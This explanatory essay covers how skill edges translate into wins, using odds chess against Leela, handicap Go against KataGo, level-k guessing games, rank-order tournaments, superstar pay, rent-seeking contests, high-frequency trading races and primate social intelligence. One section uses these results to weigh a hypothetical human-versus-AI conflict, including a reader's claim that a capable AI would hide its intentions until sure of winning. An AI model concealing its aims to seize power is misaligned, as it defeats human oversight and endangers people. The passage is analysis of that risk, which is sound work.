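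Most of the million games the bots had played by December 2025 were casual online games, which probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Lichess games, suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller handicap once they start winning regularly, while those who keep losing carry on. Leela moves fast, and people tend to copy its pace even when they have time left. The games are also unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch, so some players resign early. The author guesses that these effects inflate the bot's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. One user who played more than a thousand games also distorted one of the graphs. The results from Jerusalem are more reliable because the players competed for prize money in an organised event, but they cover far fewer games.

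### Two extra stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player usually takes black and puts extra stones on the board before the game starts. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. Shin lost the first game but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Without a handicap, the best human players had lost to AI, Lee Sedol by 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie by 3–0 in 2017.

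In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who says a two-stone handicap is worth about 18 points at the start. Morse also says that another program, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals at that handicap. If Shin had had only a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been about 3 per cent.

Shin is better than most professionals, but the conditions also helped him. FineArt's opponents play casual games with a minute per move. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The organisers had also turned down some of KataGo's features for handicap games.

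KataGo's handicap mode works somewhat like Leela's training. Developers pitted versions of KataGo that could examine many continuations against versions that could examine far fewer, and the stronger side learned aggressive moves that a weaker one could not refute. Even outside this mode, KataGo aims for a better score as well as a win, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits this aim for the program's strong moves when it is far behind.

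Misjudging an opponent can hurt a player's chances. In the second game, Shin chose a complicated opening sequence that filled much of a corner, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Morse thinks KataGo overestimated how hard the sequence would be for Shin, who had memorised the correct moves by studying with KataGo. Shin won the game by 4.5 points.

### From board games to real conflicts

The Leela results weaken titotal's reply to Miles, because they show that an engine designed for handicaps can overcome a much larger disadvantage than an ordinary engine can. Some handicaps are still too large. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela within 40 minutes when it was missing both bishops and both knights. But titotal's experiment gives little idea of how large a disadvantage an AI could overcome in a conflict with humans, as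 titotal acknowledges.

Skill is more valuable in real conflicts than in chess because information can be secret, allies can change sides, and new technology can change what is possible. Generals have won battles against much larger armies. One of titotal's readers objected that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so people might never get to use their early advantage. Another pointed out that people reliably beat computer opponents in strategy games even when the designers give the computer far more resources.

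Other features favour the side with more resources. If the world's armed forces faced an AI that still relied on people for electricity and computers, the imbalance could be far larger than a missing queen. Physical limits matter too, and titotal observes that even a very intelligent AI would find it hard to stop a missile already on its way to its server farm.

Leela's bots also had an advantage that an AI might lack in a real conflict. Their networks trained on hundreds of thousands of handicap games, under the same rules as the real games and against good imitations of human players. Nobody can rehearse a war or a political struggle that accurately. An AI could learn about people by reading their writing and talking to them, but it might still misjudge what they knew, as KataGo apparently did with Shin's opening.

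If the effect of thinking time in chess carries over to conflicts, people would need a smaller advantage in resources to beat a more skilled opponent when they had time to check each decision than when they had to respond within seconds.

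## How far does it pay to think ahead of an opponent?

KataGo lost a handicap game to Shin Jinseo partly because it apparently underestimated how well he would play moves he had memorised. Anyone who tries to exploit an opponent can similarly underestimate or overestimate them. Experiments with simple games show how many steps ahead people think and what they gain by thinking further.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

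Suppose a large group of people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Economists use this game to study level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player takes in thinking about the others. A level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, and a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1. The general formula, as *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) sets it out, is

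guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

| Level | Average the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

With endless steps of reasoning, the guess would reach zero, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If everyone chose zero, nobody could gain by changing only their own guess. But zero is a poor guess when the others have not reasoned that far. In a room full of level-1 players, the average is 33.3 and the winning number is 22.2. A level-2 player guesses it exactly, a level-3 player misses by 7.4, and the level-1 players miss by 11.1. Someone who guesses zero misses by 22.2. The best guess is one step beyond the others, even for a player who could reason further.

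Real groups are mixed, so the best guess often falls between two levels. If half the room is at level 0 and half at level 1, the winning number is 27.8. A player's guess also depends on the starting point they assume. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives the example of a level-2 player who expects the others to start from 60 and answer with 40, and so chooses two-thirds of 40.

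With only two players, none of this guesswork is necessary, because the lower number always wins and so a player who chooses zero cannot lose. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses the two-player game to identify people who notice this.

Most people think only a few steps ahead. According to *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), choices in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments clustered around one or two steps of reasoning, and 84 per cent of participants in a later study by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein made choices consistent with zero to three steps.

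### Do cleverer players earn more?

In *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2015) gave 780 students an intelligence test of visual patterns to complete, and split the students in each session into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. Groups of three then played ten rounds of a guessing game in which the target was 70 per cent of the average guess and the winner of each round received six dollars. The players knew which half each member of their group came from, and saw everyone's guesses after each round.

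In the first round, high and low scorers guessed almost the same numbers, 42.9 and 43.6 on average. Differences appeared as they learned. In mixed groups, the high scorers earned $3.56 more than the low scorers over the ten rounds, in which average earnings were $20. Their lead grew from 27 cents a round in the first half of the game to 44 cents in the second half, and reached 79 cents in the final round. Their average guess was barely lower than the low scorers', which suggests that they earned more by adapting their guesses to the situation.

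In groups made up entirely of high scorers, all three players chose zero in 29 per cent of the last two rounds, compared with 13 per cent in groups of low scorers. The high-scoring groups earned no more, because every group shared the same six dollars per round. In mixed groups, high scorers earned more than low scorers, but their ability did not raise the group's total earnings.

Gill and Prowse also estimated each player's level, treating a player who copied the group's previous average as level 0. High scorers averaged level 1.97 when grouped with other high scorers and 1.76 in mixed groups, so they reasoned further against more able opponents. Low scorers averaged 1.63 when grouped with other low scorers and 1.52 in mixed groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

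The next table shows what a high scorer would have earned in rounds 2 to 10 by staying at one level, according to Gill and Prowse's simulations.

| Level | Earnings in mixed groups (dollars) | Earnings among high scorers (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.69 | 7.83 |
| 1 | 14.75 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 21.22 | 19.14 |
| 3 | 24.27 | 21.96 |
| 4 | 23.42 | 22.59 |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 earns a player 63 cents more among high scorers but 85 cents less in mixed groups. Most players would have earned more by reasoning at a higher level than they did. Levels 3 and 4 probably did so well partly because the groups were small. If two opponents guess the same number, a third player wins with any lower guess, even zero, but in a large group the same guess could be much too low.

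The game also rewarded qualities that an intelligence test does not measure. Among 270 players who completed personality questionnaires, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of agreeableness and emotional stability earned about 13 cents more per round. A one standard deviation difference in intelligence test scores was worth about 11 cents per round.

### Beliefs about beliefs

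In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij used simulated players to test much longer chains of reasoning. A zero-order player expects the opponent to repeat past choices. A first-order player assumes the opponent is zero-order and plans accordingly, a second-order player assumes the opponent is first-order, and so on.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors have both been choosing rock. A zero-order player expects rock again and plays paper. A first-order player expects paper and plays scissors, and a second-order player expects scissors and plays rock. A third-order player expects rock and plays paper, as a zero-order player would.

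The simulated players could switch to simpler reasoning when it gave better predictions. In matches of 20 games, first-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents one order below them. Third-order players beat second-order players only narrowly. At the fourth order, the advantage disappeared, and the faster learner usually won.

Third-order players also gained little in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five options, and in a bidding game in which each player had tokens worth 1 to 5 and could use each only once. This suggests that their small gain in ordinary rock-paper-scissors was not just due to there being only three moves to predict. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found similarly diminishing returns beyond the second order among simulated traders.

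The 2013 simulations suggest why. When a second-order player meets a third-order one, all its predictions start to fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to simple play. When the third-order player adjusts, the second-order player's predictions start to work again and it switches once more. This constant switching makes the second-order player hard to predict. A player designed differently might cope better with such an opponent, so the limit at the second order may not hold in general.

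In rock-paper-scissors programming contests, the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random earned only an average score, because it cannot exploit patterns in opponents' choices. The program that won in 2000 looked for such patterns and allowed for the possibility that its opponents were doing the same.

### Lucky habits and new situations

Reasoning further is an advantage only over players who would choose worse. *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl 1991) models a population in which some players always use one fixed strategy and others reason to various depths. Types that get higher payoffs become more common. Stahl expected smarter types to take over and found that they did not. If play settles down, every type survives, because some of the unthinking players happen to have the right fixed strategy, and "being right is just as good as being smart". If reasoning also reduces a player's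 payoff by an amount that keeps rising with depth, there is a limit to how smart the survivors can be.

In the two-player guessing game, for example, someone who always says zero out of habit does as well as someone who worked out that zero cannot lose, and with less effort. Mohlin (2009) let players partly observe each other's types and still found that, under plausible assumptions, different and fairly unsophisticated types end up coexisting.

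Stahl mostly studied populations that play the same game repeatedly. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2014), Robalino and Robson instead keep adding new outcomes to the game. Players know their own preferences but have to learn other people's. Naive players treat each new game as unrelated to earlier ones, while sophisticated players infer other players' preferences from their choices.

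If one player chooses left or right and then another does the same, the game has four possible endings. When each ending can have any of 20 outcomes, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, different games. The second player's preferences, however, consist of only 190 comparisons between pairs of outcomes. A sophisticated first player who has learned those comparisons can handle all 160,000 games, but a naive one has to experience each game separately.

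Robalino and Robson prove that sophisticated players who use this knowledge well eventually take over, even if their reasoning puts them at a slight disadvantage. Players who follow a fixed habit cannot match them, because the habit will be wrong in some share of the new games. The result requires new outcomes to appear at a moderate rate. If they appear too quickly, nobody can learn the preferences in time, and if they appear too slowly, naive players learn the games themselves.

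Their result contrasts with Stahl's, but it concerns a particular kind of depth. It shows that understanding what an opponent wants can be valuable for a long time. It gives much less support for adding a fourth or fifth step of reasoning about what each player thinks the other is thinking.

### When knowing more makes a player worse off

For someone who faces no opponent, free information can never lower the expected payoff. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to work that Hosiasson published in 1931. Let P(e) be the probability of seeing evidence e, and U(a, e) the expected payoff from action a given that evidence. Then

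Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ U(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × U(a, e)

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who looks at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is that of someone who chooses first. The left side cannot be smaller because, whatever the evidence turns out to be, the best action for that case does at least as well as an action fixed in advance. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a related result, that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

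Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that Good's conclusion does not always hold. The proof assumes that looking at the evidence changes nothing else that affects the payoff. This assumption can fail when another player knows about the evidence, since that player may behave differently because of it.

This example adapts an argument the economist Jack Hirshleifer made in 1971. Ann will harvest 100 sacks of grain if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. Ben will harvest 100 sacks if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. The two kinds of summer are equally likely. The farmers can agree to pool their harvests and take 50 sacks each. Each values s sacks at √s, so the first few sacks matter most. Before they make the agreement, a perfect forecast becomes available.

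| Who sees the forecast | Ann's expected value | Ben's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Ann, without Ben's knowledge | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Ann, and Ben knows it | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If Ann secretly has the forecast, she agrees to share when her own crop will fail and refuses when it will succeed. Once Ben knows that she has it, he infers from her willingness to share that his own harvest will be good, so he turns her down. Ann loses her insurance even though she knows more than before and reasons correctly. She could avoid the loss by signing the agreement before looking at the forecast.

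The forecast could not do this harm in a two-player zero-sum game. Ann could still use any strategy she had before, and it would guarantee her the same minimum payoff whatever Ben knew. The forecast does harm in the farmers' case because it destroys an agreement that benefits both of them.

Better information can also leave a player worse off. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes games in which the player who knows more about economic conditions earns less in the only equilibrium, because that player may be less sure what the other will do. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir) analyses how an informed outsider can manipulate the result of a game by choosing what to tell the players.

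### The advantage of fewer options

Bargainers can also gain by limiting their own ability to respond, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at 20,000 dollars but wants to pay only 16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person and will lose 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. A price of 17,000 would now cost him 22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller willing to accept as little as 15,000 then does best by selling for 16,000.

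The bet works only if the seller hears about it in time. A seller who has already made a similar bet against accepting less than 18,000 cannot compromise either, and the sale falls through. The buyer also needs a good idea of the seller's lowest price, since a bet that rules out every price the seller would accept would prevent the sale. Intelligence still helps in choosing a commitment, but once bargaining starts, a buyer who is free to respond to every argument may end up paying more.

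### When further steps keep paying

Deeper reasoning remains valuable when opponents also improve, provided that a player can tell how deeply they reason. In Gill and Prowse's experiment, low scorers grouped with other low scorers earned $5.75 less than the best type would have earned in their place. In mixed groups, they faced abler opponents but did not reason more deeply, and their shortfall was $7.75. High scorers adjusted their reasoning to their opponents, and their shortfall was about $4.60 in both kinds of group.

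The next step of reasoning also has to change the player's choice noticeably. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, a level-10 player guesses 0.87 and a level-11 player guesses 0.58, so if the rules allow only whole numbers, both choose 1. New games or new opponents can make further reasoning useful again, unless they arrive faster than anyone can learn about them. The gain must also be worth the effort, and against an opponent who has started to play erratically, another step may gain almost nothing.

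When both sides must agree, a player's reputation also matters. If Ben expects Ann to use every forecast to her own advantage, better forecasting will not help her unless she can promise not to use her forecasts against him.

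## How do prizes magnify small differences in skill?

In Gill and Prowse's guessing game, the winner of each round took the whole six dollars, even if another player's guess was almost as close. Promotions often work the same way, because a company that needs a new president can choose only one of its vice-presidents. A popular singer can also earn far more than a slightly worse one, but for a different reason. Recordings reach millions of listeners, so even a small difference in quality is worth a lot in total.

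### Pay that depends on rank

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models two workers who compete for a promotion. Each worker's output is their skill, μ, plus luck. They can raise their skill at a cost C(μ), and each further improvement costs more than the last. Whoever produces more earns W₁ and the other earns W₂, however narrow the margin.

A small improvement changes the result only if the two workers would otherwise have finished almost level. Let g be the probability density of the difference between one worker's luck and the other's. When the workers are equally skilled, each extra unit of skill raises the chance of winning by about g(0), so it is worth (W₁ − W₂) × g(0). Both keep improving until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

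(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit of skill. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, so raising both prizes by the same amount attracts more people to the contest but gives them no reason to work harder.

Suppose the effect of luck on each manager's output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £100,000. Then g(0) is 1/(2√π × 100,000), so an extra £1,000 of output raises a manager's chance of promotion by 0.28 percentage points. If the promotion is worth £300,000, this increase is worth about £846. Each manager therefore raises output until another £1,000 would take £846 worth of effort.

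The company would prefer them to continue until the cost reached £1,000, the value of the extra output. A prize gap of about £354,000 would achieve this. If luck mattered twice as much, the gap would have to be twice as large. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's pay may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills do not. The president's salary gives everyone below a reason to work for the job.

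When two equally productive managers compete for a promotion that pays £354,000 more, one who becomes £10,000 more productive raises their chance of winning from 50 to about 53 per cent. On average, that adds £10,000 to their pay, which matches their extra productivity. But after the contest, one manager earns £354,000 more than the other, and which one is mostly a matter of luck.

A fixed standard, with a bonus for every manager who beats it, could create the same incentive. Lazear and Rosen argue that companies often prefer rank because it is easier to see who did better than to measure each person's output. Comparing managers also removes the effect of a bad year that hurts them all equally. But if both managers improve by £50,000, both are more likely to beat a fixed standard, while still only one can be promoted.

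### One performer, millions of customers

In a separate 1981 article, Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers earn so much more than those just below them, when most of the audience can barely tell the difference. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes the two parts of his answer. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since hearing several mediocre singers does not make up for missing an outstanding one. Second, a single performer can serve a huge audience. Living Economics gives the example of an author who tells a story to a publisher once, after which the publisher can print as many copies as it likes.

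Suppose listeners will pay 50p more for the better of two singers. In a hall with 1,000 seats, the difference in skill is worth £500 a night. If 10 million people buy a recording, the same difference is worth £5 million. This can happen even if neither singer responds to the other or knows that the other exists. A better singer could still take the audience away, but the size of the market determines how much that audience is worth.

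For chief executives, company size plays the same role as audience size. An executive who raises a company's value by 0.01 per cent adds $100,000 if the company is worth $1 billion, and $10 million if it is worth $100 billion. The largest companies can therefore outbid the rest for the best executives. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier built a model on this idea and used it to infer executives' talent from their pay.

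In 2004 the median pay among the 500 best-paid American chief executives was $8.34 million, and the company ranked 250th by size was worth about $25 billion. Gabaix and Landier estimate that having the country's best chief executive for a year, at no extra cost, would raise this company's value by only 0.016 per cent, or about $4 million. Yet in their model the best executive is paid 530 per cent more than the executive ranked 250th, or $44 million more. Only a far larger company would gain enough from the best executive to justify that extra pay.

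The 530 per cent comes from an idealised curve rather than from actual pay. The curve assumes that company sizes follow Zipf's law, so that the largest company is worth 250 times as much as the 250th largest. This would make the largest company worth more than $6 trillion, far more than any company was worth in 2004. The finding that talent differs little has simpler support. If a company worth $25 billion won't pay $25 million more for a better chief executive, it presumably expects that person to add less than 0.1 per cent to its value.

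### Talent, luck and bargaining power

Gabaix and Landier's estimate of talent depends on the assumption that companies pay executives what they are worth. The pay of American chief executives and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, which supports this assumption. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that company values fell by 17 per cent and pay by 28 per cent between 2007 and 2009, then rose by 19 and 22 per cent respectively over the next two years.

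The model does much worse at explaining executive pay before 1970. Pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, even as companies grew. Japanese chief executives also earned only about a third as much as Americans at companies of the same size. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in both cases mostly promoted from within instead of bidding for outsiders, so there was less of a market for talent.

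Critics such as Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that executives have too much influence over the boards that set their pay. Gabaix and Landier reply that if this influence explained the whole increase in pay since 1980, the average chief executive would be "stealing" about 80 per cent of their pay, which they find implausible. But influence could still explain part of the increase. In Gabaix and Landier's own model, when a few badly run companies overpay, others have to pay more to keep their executives.

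In a 2001 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether companies reward executives for events outside their control. They found that oil companies paid their chief executives more when the oil price rose. Pay depended less on such luck at companies with a large shareholder on the board, which suggests that weak oversight is part of the reason executives are paid for luck.

Luck may also decide who becomes a star. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, argues that people often can't show their talent until someone hires them. Employers keep paying well for performers with a known record, even mediocre ones, instead of trying newcomers who might be better. Pay is then high because few people have had the chance to prove themselves, rather than because few have the talent. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes Rosen's view that stars must be more talented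 than other artists. In Adler's account, people enjoy an artist more when they can talk about the artist with others, so whoever gets a small early lead in popularity can keep it.

These objections make high pay weaker evidence of great skill. Rosen's point about large markets still holds, since a small improvement is worth more when it reaches more people.

### Using up the prize

The managers' effort is useful to the company even when they lose. In other contests, such as lobbying for a government licence, effort may do nothing except change who wins. The raffle version of Tullock's contest, with a decisiveness r of 1, shows how much two rivals waste. If they spend x and y on a prize worth V, the first rival's average profit is

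V × x/(x + y) − x

Another pound of spending raises the first rival's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so the rival should keep spending until

V × y/(x + y)² = 1

When the rivals are equal, they spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each spends a quarter of the prize. For a prize of £100, each spends £25 and makes an average profit of £25, so together they spend half the prize.

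Both would do better if they could agree to spend £1 each, because each would still win half the time and make £49 on average. But if one of them kept to the agreement, the other could spend £9, win 90 per cent of the time and make £81 on average. More decisive contests are more wasteful. Each rival spends r × V/4, so when r reaches 2, their combined spending equals the prize.

Now suppose that one rival is more skilled, so that each pound they spend counts as much as a pounds from the other. Repeating the calculation for both sides shows that they still spend equal amounts:

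spending by each side = V × a/(1 + a)²

For a prize of £100, this gives:

| Skill ratio (a) | Stronger side's chance | Each side spends | Stronger side's average profit | Weaker side's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | £25.00 | £25.00 | £25.00 |
| 2 | 67% | £22.22 | £44.44 | £11.11 |
| 3 | 75% | £18.75 | £56.25 | £6.25 |
| 10 | 91% | £8.26 | £82.64 | £0.83 |

If one rival is a times as skilled as the other, it makes a² times as much profit, so a rival who is twice as skilled makes four times as much. The contest magnifies the difference because both sides spend the same amount competing, but the stronger one wins more often.

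### When one side is far ahead

As the skill gap widens, both sides spend less effort, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one will probably win anyway. If V is the value of the prize and E is the stronger side's chance of winning, each side spends V × E(1 − E). The slope of the Elo curve is also proportional to E(1 − E), so effort is highest where a little more skill would change the chance of winning most.

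Unequal ability reduces effort in promotion contests too. If one of the two managers is £200,000 more productive and the promotion is worth £300,000, another £1,000 of output is worth only £311 to either of them, compared with £846 when they were equally productive. Lazear and Rosen show that a company that knows its managers' abilities can restore the incentive with a handicap. Extra stones for the weaker player in Go have a similar effect. But where effort is pure waste, a lopsided contest is better for everyone combined, because the rivals waste less effort competing for the prize.

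In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who fall behind become discouraged. In their laboratory experiments, participants decided how much to invest in research and development. The researchers increased competition by reducing the profit two firms earned when their technology was equally good.

Fiercer competition can make moving ahead worth more and catching up worth less. In an invented example, a firm earns £15 million if it is ahead of its rival, £10 million if the two are level, and nothing if it is behind. Moving ahead from a level position is then worth £5 million, and catching up is worth £10 million. If fiercer competition cuts the profit of level firms to £2 million each, moving ahead becomes worth £13 million and catching up only £2 million.

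The participants responded as this reasoning suggests. With more competition, those who were level invested significantly more, while those who were behind invested less, particularly when they had little time left. The results are good evidence that competition caused the change, because the researchers set its level themselves. Competition discouraged those who were behind by making catching up less profitable, whereas in Tullock's contest the prize stays the same and the weaker side is discouraged because its effort is less likely to win it.

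### Racing to trade first

High-speed trading is a real contest whose prize economists have measured. Suppose a trader offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the American stock market for $100.00 each. The price of a related contract in Chicago then jumps, and the shares are now worth $100.05. The trader tries to cancel the offer while others try to buy at the old price. They all see the jump at about the same time, so whoever has the fastest computer wins.

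Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that the exchanges' rules create this race. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so whoever's order arrives first makes a profit, even when everyone gets the news at the same moment. Trading firms therefore pay for microwave links between cities, computers inside the exchange's own building, and highly skilled staff. Traders who offer to buy and sell shares know that faster rivals will sometimes trade at their outdated prices before they can change them, so they charge investors more to cover the losses.

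Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, which hides the losers of each race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. For the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies on the exchange, they found:

| Measure | Result |
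|---|---|
| Races per company | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Average value of winning | about £2 |
| Share of trading volume in races | about 22% |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The margins are so small that in about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after a loser's and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. At £2 a race, the prizes in these 100 companies' shares still total more than £100,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They cost investors about 50p on a £10,000 trade, and removing them would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

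The private return to speed is high. A firm that is usually five microseconds too late can start winning races all day if it becomes ten microseconds faster. But if every firm becomes ten microseconds faster, the same firms win the same races, and share prices reflect the news ten microseconds sooner. It is hard to see how investors benefit from that. The $5 billion is the value of the prizes, not what firms spend to win them. But in Tullock's contest with r = 1, six equal firms would together spend five-sixths of the prize, compared with half for two firms, so firms may spend much of the $5 billion on becoming faster.

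Computerisation also made trading much cheaper overall, mostly from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and Budish and his co-authors want to keep those gains. They propose that exchanges collect orders over a fraction of a second and process them together in an auction. A firm would then gain almost nothing by arriving a few microseconds early, so firms would have to compete by offering better prices. The engineers who now shave microseconds off each message would have more reason to work on something investors value.

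### Does competition produce more innovation?

When companies compete by improving their products, customers can gain even if no company gains on its rivals. The effect of competition on innovation is harder to measure than the value of a trading race, because economists need measures of both competition and innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated an industry as more competitive when its profit margins were lower.

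"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" found that innovation rises as competition increases and then falls. On its fitted curve, innovation peaks when profits are about 5 per cent of sales. Compared with that peak, industries produce about 36 per cent fewer citation-weighted patents when margins are 10 per cent, and about 44 per cent fewer when margins are zero.

They explain the curve with the same reasoning that explains the laboratory results. Where competition is weak, rivals tend to stay level, so more competition gives them a stronger reason to pull ahead. But more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged laggard once competition is strong, and further competition then makes catching up even less attractive.

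Innovation could also affect competition, since a successful invention may drive rivals out of the market. To address this, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used changes in competition that followed government decisions, such as the privatisation of British steel and telephone companies, and found a similar curve.

Later tests disagree about the falling half of the curve. Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. This result and the British one could both be right if British rivals were closer to each other in technology than American ones, and Hashmi found some evidence that they were. *Competition & Innovation* (2014) reports no sign that competition held innovation back in American manufacturing over more than two decades. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, in a database of replications, lists a 2011 reanalysis by Correa, which concluded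 that the original study's inverted U does not hold.

The statistician Andrew Gelman re-examined the British data after Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who co-wrote the study, won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The blog post *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) points out that the dots on the original graph look more like a curve that flattens out than one that turns down. The original study fitted a quadratic curve, which cannot level off and stay level.

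Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, then tried a more flexible curve and still found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99 per cent. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. If some industries consist mostly of closely matched rivals and others mostly of leaders and laggards, as in the theory, there is little reason to expect the same shape in both.

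The evidence that close rivals innovate more under pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular amount of competition is best. Patents are also only a rough measure of useful innovation. A company may patent an invention that improves its own product or one that mainly stops a rival from improving theirs, and the two count equally unless later inventors cite one more often.

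## Did rivalry drive the growth of primate brains?

Some biologists think rivalry within species enlarged the brains of monkeys, apes and people, much as companies that innovate to keep up with each other can spend heavily and still end up level. A human brain is about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so it must have brought benefits that outweighed the energy it used. It may have helped our ancestors find food, which is close to a fixed problem, since fruit trees do not become harder to find as monkeys get better at finding them. Or it may have helped them deal with members of their own species, who could become more intelligent too.

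### An easy life in the forest

Captive apes can solve difficult laboratory puzzles, but the psychologist Humphrey wrote in *The social function of intellect* (1976) that he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play.

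Many practical skills depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Chimpanzees catch termites by pushing probes into the mound, and a researcher who tried this could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to put it. He learned best by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey concluded that extra cleverness soon stops helping with such tasks, and compared them to a school exam on which even Einstein could not score above 100%.

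Group life is more demanding, because other animals react. Humphrey compared it to chess, in which each player has to plan for several possible replies. If animals that outwit their companions have more offspring, their abilities spread through the population, and the next generation faces cleverer companions. Humphrey called this an evolutionary ratchet. He expected it to stop when intelligence became a burden, probably because social disputes left too little time to find food.

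Humphrey saw social life as more than rivalry. Groups protect the young while they learn from their elders, and he thought the main role of creative intelligence was to hold society together. His evidence that finding food is easy is fairly weak, because two comfortable months do not rule out a bad season every few years in which the cleverer gorillas are more likely to survive.

### Deception, alliances and learning

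Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted Humphrey's paper in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its best-known name. According to The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, they wrote in the preface that they expected critics to complain that the name emphasised the nastier side of primate behaviour. Byrne (2018) explains in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* that they also meant the name to cover friendship, reconciliation and mutual help, as long as these eventually benefit the animal or its relatives.

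Deception is the clearest case of one animal gaining at another's expense. Byrne describes a young monkey that sees an adult with good food and screams as if under attack. Its high-ranking mother drives the adult away, and the young monkey gets the food. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* compares reports of such tricks across species, allowing for how much researchers had studied each one. Baboons and especially chimpanzees deceive unusually often, but there are no reports from the strepsirhines, the group that includes lemurs.

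Dunbar (1998) reports in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* that deception is also more common in species with a large neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of the reasoning. But a deceiver need not understand what its victim believes. Byrne thinks most cases require only a good memory and fast learning. The young monkey may once have screamed in real fright and remembered what happened next.

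Many monkeys form alliances by grooming unrelated companions, who later help them in fights. If a large neocortex serves to manage these alliances, species that have one should keep larger circles of grooming partners, and a male's rank should matter less for his mating success, because weaker males can team up or win over females. Dunbar cites studies that found both patterns. Allies both benefit, though often at the expense of a third animal. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) simulated players with small neural networks for brains and found that decisions about when to cooperate can also set off an arms race in intelligence.

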